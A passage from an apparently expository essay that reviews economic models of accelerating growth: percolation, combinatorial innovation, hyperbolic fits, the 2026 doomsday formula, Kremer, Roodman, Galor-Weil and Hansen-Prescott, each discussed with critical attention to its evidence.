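The model is hard to connect to an economy. Hanel and colleagues offer the Industrial Revolution and the Renaissance as examples, and suggest that weaker religious restrictions increased the number of usable rules, but they do not fit the model to data. Nobody has a list of all possible products or an estimate of how many pairs can produce each one. The upper state is also an odd description of modern growth, because the economy makes nearly everything possible and then stops adding products. For growth to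 continue for two centuries, the list of possible products would have to keep getting longer.

### Searching a space of technologies

*A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2002) applies percolation more directly to economics. In the model, each site on a lattice is a technology that is either feasible or not, and researchers search at random near the best technologies found so far. If feasible sites are sparse, a search limited to nearby sites can run out of feasible ones.

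In their simulations, a wider search makes such deadlock less likely and raises the rate of innovation until it levels off. The published version, *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005), describes an exception when feasible technologies are plentiful. Searching at a medium distance then does worse than searching very near or very far, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

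When the share of feasible technologies is near the percolation threshold, which is the critical point, the sizes of the largest innovations roughly follow a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. When the share is higher, a lognormal distribution fits better. According to Silverberg and Verspagen, real innovations seem to follow one or the other. The data therefore cannot show whether technology is near a critical point.

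The model also does not explain an acceleration. Its control parameter is the share of technologies that are feasible, which is presumably a fact about nature, so there is no reason to expect it to cross a critical value in 1780 or 2026. *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) replaces feasible and infeasible sites with degrees of difficulty and adds firms whose research budgets grow when they succeed. This is more realistic, but if no technology is strictly impossible, the original threshold no longer applies in the same form.

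Other models describe how an innovation spreads once it exists. In *Modelling diffusion of innovations in a social network*, one agent improves its technology, and others upgrade if the advantage is worth the cost C. When C is far below 1, a single improvement sets off an avalanche of upgrades that reaches everybody, and when C is far above 1, almost nobody follows. In between, avalanche sizes follow a power law, but finite-size effects spread this pattern over a range of costs, which makes a critical point hard to locate.

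*Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for the propagation of innovations* addresses that problem with finite-size scaling, which compares runs at several sizes to infer how an infinite system would behave. It finds a transition at C = 1 and measures its exponents. This is good evidence of a genuine transition in the model, but the exponents match no known universality class, so results from other systems can't be carried over to it. The transition also concerns how evenly technology spreads among the agents, which is separate from whether progress speeds up.

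### The adjacent possible

A sudden burst may not need a critical parameter at all. Kauffman's Theory of the Adjacent Possible (TAP) holds that what can appear next depends on what exists now, because new things are combinations of old ones. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write this as

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

M is the number of items, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The sum runs from i = 2 to M, αᵢ is the fraction of combinations of i items that succeed in each step, and μ is the fraction of items that disappear.

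If every αᵢ has the same value α and nothing disappears, each step adds α(2^M − M − 1) items. Starting from two items with α = 0.1, the equation gives:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 75 | 3 × 10²¹ |

The same rule, with constant parameters, produces both the long plateau and the burst. A smaller α delays the burst but does not prevent it. Cortês and colleagues report that M passes ten billion after 85 steps at α = 0.01 and after 7,800 steps at α = 0.0001. No value of α keeps growth slow forever, so there is no critical value.

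The plateau in the table is partly an effect of scale. M grows by 5 percent in the first step and by 11 percent in the sixth, so an observer who measured growth rates would notice the acceleration early. Cortês and colleagues also study a variant in which most new items are modifications of a single old one. With their numbers, M grows by 1 percent a step at first and the burst comes after about 210 steps. There is very little warning in this variant, because the growth rate at step 160 is still within about a hundredth of its starting value.

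Loss of items does introduce a threshold. For α = 0.01 and two initial items, M dies out if μ is above 0.005 and eventually explodes if μ is below it. The threshold is an unstable steady state in M, like the break-even share of factories in the big-push example, and the number of steady states stays the same as μ changes. Starting just above the unstable state delays the explosion only a little. It takes 327 steps at μ = 0.0049, 504 at 0.00499 and 686 at 0.004999. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between μ and its critical value adds only about 180 steps, which is why Cortês and colleagues call μ "not a very crucial parameter".

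A count such as 2.2 items makes little literal sense, and real inventions arrive by chance. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) therefore treats births and deaths of items as random events. It proves that the process is certain either to explode or to die out, much like a branching process whose average number of offspring rises with M. One example, which starts with ten items and has no losses, explodes after 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. Adding a small death rate makes births and deaths nearly balance at the start. Seven of ten simulated histories then explode and three die out, and the outcome remains uncertain until M reaches about a hundred.

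The simulations also show that the explosion does not require huge combinations. When Steel and colleagues allow at most four items to combine, the explosion comes only slightly later, at about 250 instead of 242. Pairs alone would be enough, since the number of pairs grows as M². The result depends on the assumption that a fixed fraction of all combinations succeeds in every step.

That assumption is hard to believe at large M, because somebody has to try the combinations, and a hundred items can form 4,950 pairs and almost four million groups of four. Cortês and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of invention by the number of inventors, but leave this for later work. They also note that the equation produces the same combinations again at every step. Subtracting the repeats barely slows growth when every combination succeeds (2, 3, 6, 59, and then 6 × 10¹⁷), but a limit set by the number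 of inventors could matter far more. If the number of trials grew only as fast as the number of inventors, the burst would require either rapid growth in the number of inventors or a rising success rate.

Other models of recombination have thresholds. Frenken, Izquierdo and Zeppini (2010) combine recombination with network externalities, which make a technology more valuable as more people use it. In their model, recombination creates short-cuts between technologies, but moving to a new one requires a critical mass of innovators. The threshold arises because people are reluctant to leave a popular technology, and recombination helps them cross it.

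### What the combinatorial models explain

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, use TAP to explain the Industrial Revolution without a special cause. They argue that people have always tinkered with existing goods, and that this was bound to produce a long quiet period followed by a take-off. In their account, the take-off happened in England around 1800 largely by accident. Bad institutions can slow the process, but any positive rate of success eventually leads to a take-off.

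The model explains why a take-off happened at some point, but it explains much less about the timing. Without losses, the model's waiting time is inversely proportional to the rate of success. If that rate had been 10 percent lower from AD 1 onwards, a take-off in 1800 would instead have come around 2000. The institutions and beliefs that other historians emphasise could easily change the rate by that much, so they would still determine when the take-off happened, which is what most of those historians are trying to explain.

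Koppl and colleagues calibrate the model to world output from AD 1 to 2015 and obtain a reasonable fit. However, the model has nine parameters and takes population from historical estimates. World population rose more than fortyfold over the period, so much of the rise in output comes from the population data supplied to the model.

Koppl and colleagues use M as the level of technology in the production function and allow up to four goods to combine. Once combinations of four dominate, the growth rate of M is proportional to M³, which corresponds to β = −3 and no role for researchers in the idea production function. Doubling the variety of goods would therefore multiply the growth rate of technology by eight. However, growth in the United States has stayed roughly steady while the variety of goods has increased enormously, and Jones estimates β there at about +3. The combinatorial model could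 therefore be right about the approach to the Industrial Revolution but badly wrong about what followed.

The most extensive comparison with data comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. They make time continuous and derive different growth curves according to which combinations count:

- If all combinations count, with success falling by a constant factor for each extra item, dM/dt is proportional to e^(bM) for some constant b. The rate of new items then follows a hyperbola, while M itself rises only as a logarithm. They apply this to two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation.
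- If only pairs count, dM/dt is proportional to M², and M itself follows a hyperbola. They apply this to world population.
- If output grows in proportion to output times population, and population varies as the square root of output, the exponent is 3/2. They apply this to world GDP.
- If patents are combinations of technology codes, the categories that the patent office uses, then the number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes. Because the codes increased roughly linearly with time until about 1980, patents grew exponentially, with no singularity.

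The curves follow the historical series fairly well, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism. The pair model of population assumes that births rise with the number of possible couples, so doubling a population would quadruple its births. This is unrealistic because people don't have twice as many children when their country has twice as many people. More plausibly, the M² term arises because larger populations produce more ideas and can therefore feed more people, but the curve fits both explanations equally well. For patents, the model uses the number of codes as its measure of time and doesn't explain why that number grows.

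The population curve also fails for recent years, where it is easiest to check. Its fitted parameter implies that the present population should grow by about 120 million people a year, while the actual average between 2020 and 2023 was about 75 million. Bellina and colleagues count this as agreement, but the percentage growth rate has been falling since about 1970, whereas it would rise under hyperbolic growth.

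The fitted hyperbolas reach infinity in 2084 for population, 2048 for GDP, 2058 (with an error of 18 years) for one list of milestones, and 2016 for the other. Bellina and colleagues do not trust these dates, which depend heavily on where the data end. They attribute the infinities to the step from discrete to continuous time, since the discrete equations give a finite value at every date. Their discrete version puts the next two milestones around 2045 and 2065 and continues past the supposed singularity.

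## Hyperbolic growth and finite-time singularities

The dates at which fitted hyperbolas reach infinity come from a short calculation. Suppose that technology grows according to

dA/dt = g A^(1+ε)

from a starting level of A = 1. The growth rate is then gA^ε, so g is the growth rate at the start, and the excess exponent ε determines how strongly better technology speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by A^(1+ε) and integrating gives

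A = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket falls to zero and A goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(εg). This is a finite-time singularity, or blow-up.

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each one takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and ε = 1, the doublings take 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on, for a total of 50 years. If ε = 0.1, the first doubling takes 33.5 years and each later one is only 7 percent shorter than the one before, so the total is 500 years.

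| ε | Blow-up after | A after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | never | 6.2 | 1.67% |
| −0.01 | never | 7.2 | 1.96% |
| 0 | never | 7.4 | 2.00% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 years | 7.5 | 2.04% |
| 0.1 | 500 years | 9.3 | 2.50% |
| 1 | 50 years | – | – |

Moving ε from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the long-run outcome from growth that fades towards zero to growth that becomes infinite. But over the first century the two paths are almost the same, and their growth rates end up 0.08 percentage points apart. If yearly growth fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 points, even a fifty-year average is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so nobody could tell from the growth record which side of the threshold the economy was on.

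This matters for any argument that growth will suddenly accelerate because the system will cross a threshold. The growth rate doubles only after A has risen by a factor of 2^(1/ε), which is 2 for ε = 1, about a thousand for ε = 0.1 and about 10³⁰ for ε = 0.01. If technology could improve at most a millionfold before reaching physical limits, an ε of 0.01 would raise growth from 2 percent to at most 2.3 percent. Faster initial growth brings the blow-up date closer but does not change how much A must rise for the growth rate to double. For AI research done entirely by machines, where ε is λ − β, the size of ε therefore matters as much as its sign.

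### Growth faster than exponential without a singularity

For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), with f positive, the time that A needs to go from A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If dA/dt = f(A), A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity converges. The integral converges when f = gA^(1+ε) for any positive ε, however small, but diverges when f = gA, because the integral of 1/A is log A, which has no upper limit.

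Between these cases lies

dA/dt = g A log A

The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also has no upper limit, so there is no finite-time singularity. The growth rate is g log A, and log A grows exponentially. Starting from log A = 1 with g = 2 percent, technology improves about 600-fold in a century, compared with 7.4-fold under exponential growth, and by then it is growing by 15 percent a year. This path eventually overtakes every exponential, and it grows much faster than the ε = 0.01 path for almost all of the 5,000 years before that path reaches its singularity. If growth is instead proportional to A (log A)², the singularity returns, and technology reaches infinity after 50 years from the same start.

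Models of history have differed in whether growth leads to a singularity. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes a 1988 model by Ronald Lee in which population and technology stimulate each other. Their growth rates depend on the logarithms of the two quantities, so both can grow ever faster without reaching a singularity. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, uses a similar economic mechanism but with powers in place of logarithms, which produces a singularity.

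Data cannot determine which form of f is right in the limit, because whether the integral converges depends on f at arbitrarily high values of A, and observations cover only the values A has already reached. A good fit can show that growth has accelerated with the level of technology so far, but the finite-time singularity comes from assuming that the same formula continues to hold.

### The knife edge

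In the idea production function with a constant number of researchers, ε = −β. If β is negative, technology becomes infinite in finite time. If β is positive, its growth rate keeps falling. Growth is steady and exponential only if β is exactly zero, which economists call a knife-edge result.

Charles Jones raised this as an objection to Paul Romer's growth theory, which assumes β = 0. He argued that exponential growth requires a quantity's rate of change to be exactly proportional to the quantity itself, and that nothing about research makes this likely. Economists call his argument the linearity critique. His own model puts the proportionality in population growth, where it arises naturally because twice as many people have twice as many children, other things being equal.

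The requirement turns out to be much more general. Suppose that the growth rates of technology A and some other stock K depend on powers of both:

g_A = c A^p K^q and g_K = d A^u K^v

g_A stays constant only if changes in A and K cancel, so that p·g_A + q·g_K = 0. Similarly, g_K stays constant only if u·g_A + v·g_K = 0. Both conditions can hold with non-zero growth only if pv = qu, and almost any small change to an exponent breaks this equality.

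Jones's model satisfies the equality, though this is easy to miss. Its second stock is the research workforce L, which grows at a fixed rate n, so u and v are both zero and the equality becomes 0 = 0. The model allows a wide range of values for β because it assumes that the workforce's growth rate depends on neither technology nor the size of the workforce. That assumption is also a knife-edge condition, but a more believable one.

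According to Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, growth models still need at least one exact condition under any broader definition of regular growth. This includes, for example, a model that makes the economy follow a logistic curve exactly. Growiec credits Li, Christiaans and his own 2007 work with showing that assuming exponential growth itself creates the requirement, whatever mechanism the model uses.

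Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) answer the critique by arguing that innovation-based growth theory is more general than it appears. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, accepts that microeconomic evidence has not confirmed the exact strength of spillovers that most models need, and attributes the puzzle to how economists understand sustained growth. Jones's answer, that the exact proportion belongs to population, now looks weaker because, as Roodman points out, population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at much the same rate.

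A knife edge is also less of a problem if growth only has to stay steady for a century rather than forever. With a constant workforce and β = 0.05, growth that starts at 2 percent a year is still 1.8 percent a hundred years later, which most economists would call steady. So a model only needs to be near the edge to explain the growth observed so far. This does not make Romer's version plausible, because Jones's estimate of β for the American economy is about 3, far from the edge.

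Roodman goes further, arguing that if every input to production, including population and technology, responds to output, then steady growth is a special case, and acceleration is easier to explain than the constant growth economists usually start from. This is a fair point about where the burden of explanation lies, but slowing growth is just as robust as accelerating growth, since it occurs for every negative ε. The knife edge is therefore a reason to doubt that growth will stay exponential forever, but it doesn't indicate whether growth will speed up or slow down.

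### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known hyperbola in this literature has an exact date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted one to world population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes their data as 24 estimates from the literature, covering the years from AD 0 to 1958. The result, with t as the year, was

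N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.01. The formula typically came within 7 percent of the estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

Von Foerster and his coauthors reasoned that animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so larger populations might be better at overcoming nature. They did not mean the infinite population literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in it, and the date they chose fell on a Friday the 13th.

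The forecast looked surprisingly good for three decades. The table compares the formula with population estimates, and the estimates up to 1990 are those in Kremer's data.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

Umpleby's bibliography lists follow-up articles in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online essay, plots the formula against later data and shows the two curves diverging around 2000.

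But the relationship behind the formula had failed long before that. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0 percent a year, when the formula required 1.6 percent. In the 1970s it grew by just under 1.9 percent, slightly less than required, and in the 1980s by 1.8 percent, when the formula required 2.4 percent. Roodman, in a post for Open Philanthropy, writes that population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent a year and has since halved. Population stayed above the curve for another two decades only because it had been well above it when growth began to slow.

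Anyone who checked the forecast against population counts would therefore have noticed its failure about twenty years late. Hyperbolic growth means that the growth rate rises with population size, so comparing those two would have shown the failure sooner.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered no economic mechanism, but Kremer supplied one by combining two old ideas. In the Malthusian part, output depends on technology, population and a fixed amount of land. If technology improves, people have more children until crowding on the land brings income per person back to its previous level. Population p is therefore proportional to A^(1/s), where A is the level of technology and s is land's share of output.

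The other part assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, p. Since population follows technology, population's growth rate is also proportional to p. That gives dp/dt proportional to p², which is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1.

This uses Romer's assumption of β = 0, which gives steady growth when the number of researchers is constant. Here the number of researchers rises with technology, and that second feedback loop turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Allowing for general λ and β, the growth rate of population is proportional to

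p^(λ − sβ)

In a Malthusian world, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows growth much less if land's share, s, is small, because even a small improvement in technology then supports many more people. With Jones's estimates of λ = 1 and β = 3, the exponent is zero if s is a third, so population growth is exponential. If s is a tenth, the exponent is 0.7 and population growth is strongly hyperbolic. The modern finding that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore compatible with accelerating growth in the past.

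Kremer tested the prediction on 37 population estimates going back a million years. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted growth rate at zero population was close to zero. Estimates of the exponent λ − sβ ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980. As with λ/β in modern data, only the combination can be estimated, not the separate parameters. By adding assumptions about modern growth, Kremer obtained λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, a much lower β than Jones's.

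The ancient figures are weak, and Roodman warns that different authors' estimates are not independent because they have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In reply to a related worry, Kremer argues that the historians who compiled his main series thought in terms of inventions followed by plateaus, which should have biased the data against his hypothesis. He reports that growth was 0.0007 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.04 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.07 percent from AD 1 to 1600. Only enormous errors would remove that trend, but smaller ones could easily change the exponent.

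The same trend could arise if technology accelerated by itself, regardless of population size. Kremer calculates that this would require β of about −3, the value implied by Koppl and colleagues' combinatorial model. He rejects that value because the level of technology had doubled since the Second World War without anything like an eightfold rise in its growth rate, which also counts against the combinatorial model.

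### Five separated societies

World totals provide only one history, but rising seas at the end of the last ice age created something closer to an experiment. They cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the societies with the most land should have been the most advanced when Europeans made contact around 1500.

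The societies' technology ranked in the order Kremer's model predicts. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools and could no longer make the bone tools their ancestors had used. According to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, Tasmania's isolation is the longest in known human history. The population of Flinders Island, which has an area of about 680 square kilometres, had died out. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of the four surviving societies ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

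| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The quantitative version fits the data much worse. To match the Old World's density, Kremer needs a feedback more than six times as strong as the one he estimates from world population, and even then the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The fitted values also imply that the Old World's population was growing by about 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would become infinite around 1573, whereas world population grew by about 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century.

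The ordering is still evidence that size mattered, but it does not show that the number of inventors was the reason. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, and more neighbours to trade with or copy. Either would produce the same ranking, and five cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The case of Flinders Island suggests that a hyperbolic model may also have a lower threshold. If people forget techniques as well as invent them, a small enough group loses more than it gains, and Kremer notes that this can create further steady states and paths to extinction. Roodman simulates an economy with losses of this kind from two starting points whose technology, capital and education differ by about 0.3 percent. One economy stays in a poverty trap, and the other escapes and explodes around 1800. The long quiet period before the take-off occurs because the economy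 passes close to an unstable steady state, and the date of the take-off depends on how close it passes.

### How rising incomes broke the loop

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population catches up with technology immediately. People cannot reproduce at unlimited speed, and in his fuller version this limit ends the acceleration.

While technology improves slowly, a slight rise in income is enough for population to keep pace. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep up, which it does only at higher incomes. Eventually the required growth is faster than population can grow at any income. Population growth can then no longer offset all the gains from new technology, so income per person rises much more quickly.

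As people grow richer, they eventually have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Kremer lists several explanations from the literature, including the higher value of parents' time, more education and the rising relative wages of women. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman quotes. This decline broke the link from better technology to more people, and therefore to more inventors. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the number of inventors grow at an ever faster rate.

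*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure of the doomsday formula to its neglect of finite resources. Kremer's explanation fits the record better, because population growth slowed while people were getting richer, not running out of food. The slowdown needed no outside event, because the acceleration itself raised incomes until the relationship that had sustained it no longer held.

The formula would have failed soon in any case. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the singularity, so world population would have had to double within five years of late 2016, which is impossible when people take well over a decade to mature. Such delays limit other feedback loops too. Machine researchers are of interest here partly because they would let an economy again turn better technology into more researchers, without waiting for children to grow up.

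### World output with random shocks

Gross world product, the total output of the world economy, can keep accelerating after population stops accelerating, because income per person can rise instead. Roodman therefore fits a hyperbolic model to gross world product.

Earlier fits treated history as a smooth curve with independent errors around it. In Roodman's model, each random shock alters all later growth. A plague that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it. The growth rate rises as a power of output, and another term allows for losses such as depreciation, so a society's output can decay or explode from the same starting point.

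In Roodman's preferred estimate, which uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, ε is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Under the model, starting from 2019, the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, and the median date of explosion is 2047. Other choices of data give medians of 2041 and 2060.

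The tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and there are good reasons to think it is not. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution, and since 1960 it has fallen increasingly far below the predictions. Without the random shocks, an explosion 28 years away with ε = 0.55 implies current growth of about 6.5 percent a year, but output grew only about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period.

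The predicted date also moves later as data are added. When Roodman uses data only through 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031, 31 years after the data end. Extending the data to 2019 moves the median to 2047, 28 years after the data end. A hyperbolic fit would keep predicting a date about thirty years away if growth had become roughly exponential. With an alternative series of historical output, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

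Results for other quantities are even less convincing. The model typically produces an explosion before 6600 BC when fitted to income per person, and a median explosion year of 2175 when fitted to population. It does best with total output, but for most of history growth in total output was mainly population growth, so much of the evidence for the output hyperbola comes from the period when Kremer's loop still operated.

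Roodman acknowledges the misfit but does not think it is a reason to dismiss the longer record. Economists have a straightforward theory of why growth accelerated over ten thousand years, and in his view nothing equally simple explains why it has been so steady in the richest countries since. The steady period might be a temporary deviation or the beginning of a slowdown. This is a reasonable argument that growth could accelerate again, but it gives little support to 2047 in particular.

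### Reading the infinity as a breakdown

Roodman follows Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in reading a singularity as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions it was built for. Johansen and Sornette, who also fitted accelerating oscillations to such data, argue that singularities do not exist in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

Roodman considers three factors that a growth model can ignore at first but not near its singularity. One is that invention and investment take time. An equation that treats them as continuous may be accurate when growth is 1 percent a year and quite wrong when it is 1 percent an hour. Accounting for the delays keeps output finite, but it still becomes enormous. Roodman regards AI as the most plausible way for something like that to happen.

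The model also leaves out choice. The share of output that people invest in each input follows a fixed formula, even when their circumstances change radically. People who foresaw explosive growth or a collapse would presumably save and invest differently.

Finally, Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself and that production uses up. In the simulation, the growing stock brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. The explosion then exhausts the resources, and output falls to zero. This model has the same feedback as the version that reaches infinity, so an infinity in a simplified model is not sufficient reason to dismiss the feedback.

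Reading a singularity as a breakdown of the model is sensible, but it makes the forecast very weak, because levelling off, collapse and a move to some other kind of rapid growth would all count as a change of regime. The fitted date is at most the latest time at which the formula can fail, and it can fail much earlier. World population growth slowed and left its hyperbola more than fifty years before the fitted date. World output may have done the same, since its growth began to fall behind Roodman's model in 1960, almost ninety years before the model's median date for the explosion.

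## The Industrial Revolution: a lost steady state, a new mode or steady acceleration

World output grew faster during the Industrial Revolution than Roodman's hyperbola predicts from earlier history. The difference could be due to chance or to a change of regime in the economy. Economists who favour the second explanation disagree about what changed. In some models a steady state disappears, and in others a new method of production becomes profitable. A third approach divides history into long periods, each with its own constant growth rate.

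### How population growth could remove a steady state

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997; published in the American Economic Review in 2000) presents the best-known model of a disappearing steady state. It starts with a Malthusian economy like Kremer's and adds schooling to explain how people escaped from it.

Parents in the model care about their own consumption and about the total income their children will earn. Their time is limited and an educated child takes up more of it, so they have to choose between having more children and educating the ones they have. Four assumptions then drive the result:

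1. A larger population improves technology faster.
2. Faster change makes schooling more valuable, because skills that children pick up from their parents go out of date. The speed of change matters here, whatever level technology has reached.
3. Below a critical speed of change, parents choose no schooling at all.
4. Educated adults improve technology faster.

The second and fourth assumptions form a feedback loop. In a simple numerical version, let e be years of schooling, and let G be the rate of technical progress, in percent per generation, that the population would achieve without any schooling. Suppose that each year of schooling adds 2 points, so that progress is g = G + 2e. Suppose also that parents choose no schooling when g is 10 or less, and otherwise choose

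e = 12 (1 − 10/g)

| G (percent per generation) | Steady levels of schooling (years) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 and 6, with an unstable level at 2 |
| 9 | 0 and 6.6, with an unstable level at 0.9 |
| 11 | 7.3 |

An economy without schooling stays without it while G is below 10. Once G passes 10, zero schooling is no longer a steady state, and schooling rises to about seven years while technical progress goes from 10 to 24 percent per generation.

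G rises because population grows. In the Malthusian regime, population and technology grow together, so each generation is slightly larger and slightly more inventive than the last. Population barely changes within a generation, so it is a control parameter for the loop between schooling and technology. Over thousands of years, however, it is a state variable that changes through the model's own dynamics. The economy therefore reaches the threshold without an outside shock, which is why Galor and Weil call the Malthusian state a "pseudo steady state".

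As in a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable and an unstable state meet and disappear. But the schooling curve has a kink where parents first choose to educate their children, so a small enough disturbance to schooling dies out within one generation, however close G is to 10. Recovery therefore does not slow down as G approaches the threshold. The kink also shortens the delay after G passes it. With population held fixed, schooling takes six generations to reach five years if G is 10.1, and twelve if G is 10.001. Starting a hundred times closer to the threshold doubles the delay, whereas in an ordinary saddle-node it would multiply the delay by ten.

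Two stable states are possible only if the loop is also strong enough. If a year of schooling added only half a point to technical progress, schooling would settle at 0.3 years when G is 10.1 and at two years when G is 11. It would rise smoothly from zero as G increased, with only one stable state at each value of G. Galor and Weil draw their diagrams with the stronger loop, but their general assumptions do not guarantee it.

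Fertility first rises and then falls. While parents are close to subsistence, higher wages let them feed themselves with less work, and they use the extra time to raise more children. Once they are comfortably above subsistence, the time they devote to children stops rising. Faster technical progress then leads them to have fewer children and educate each one more. In this account, fertility falls because technology is changing quickly, whereas most earlier explanations attributed the fall to high incomes.

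The model makes technical progress depend on population and schooling but not on the level of technology, so β is zero in the idea production function. If ideas get harder to find, a growing population may not be enough to reach the threshold. Jones's estimates and a land share of one third remove the acceleration from Kremer's model, and in this model they would make the Malthusian state last forever. *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development* (Galor, 2010) describes the escape as "an inevitable by-product of the process of development", but it is inevitable only if the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

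Galor has since added a second feedback loop that does not depend on population size. In *Unified Growth Theory* (Galor, 2024), some people are more inclined than others to invest in their children, and they pass this inclination on. If educated children earn more, and richer families have more surviving children, the inclination spreads and speeds up innovation. Galor's evidence includes the genealogies of nearly half a million descendants of European settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Settlers with moderate fertility had the most descendants after several generations, because their children were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read. This supports one link in the argument, but falls far short of showing that such inclinations became common enough to change the speed of invention.

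Galor calls the take-off a phase transition and compares it to water boiling in a kettle, though a footnote correctly describes the mathematics as a bifurcation. In an interview with Thought Economics, he extends the comparison to explain why some countries took off before others, since the molecules in a kettle do not all turn to gas at once. In the model itself, these differences come from features of each country, such as property rights, openness to trade and the spread of knowledge. These features help explain why England took off before China and India, which had far more people, but they also make the theory harder to test, because almost any order of take-offs would be compatible with some combination of them.

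### A second method of production

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott proposed a simpler explanation in "Malthus to Solow" (2002). Their model economy has two methods of production. The older one needs land, labour and capital, while the newer one needs only labour and capital. Both improve at constant rates that Hansen and Prescott choose in advance. Nobody uses the newer method until it is productive enough to cover the wages and interest that people earn with the older one.

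In an example without capital, a farm worker earns 1 but could produce only 0.1 in industry. If industrial productivity grows by 1 percent a year, industry remains unused for 231 years. After that, wages rise by 1 percent a year, because industrial employers can pay more each year and farmers have to match them. With a land share of one third and constant farm technology, each 1 percent rise in wages cuts farm employment by about 3 percent, so half the farm workers leave in about 23 years.

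Income per person changes from stagnation to steady growth at a definite date, although neither production method improves faster than before. The change occurs because production no longer depends on a fixed amount of land. A larger population then no longer lowers income per person, so the economy leaves the Malthusian steady state.

This threshold differs in type from Galor and Weil's. An economy without industry can still exist after the threshold, but it is unstable because the first firm to try the newer method makes a profit and others copy it. Industry grows from zero without a jump, as the use of a technique does when firms learn it from one another. In a real country, places with cheap coal or a fast stream would industrialise early, which would turn the threshold into a gradual crossover.

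The main weakness of Hansen and Prescott's model is that the newer method has to improve for centuries while nobody uses it. Galor groups the model with others that rely on technological paths set outside the model. It shows what would happen once industry became profitable, but the date of the Industrial Revolution follows from the numbers Hansen and Prescott put in.

### Hanson's sequence of exponential modes

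Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started from the data instead. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), he describes the past two million years as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

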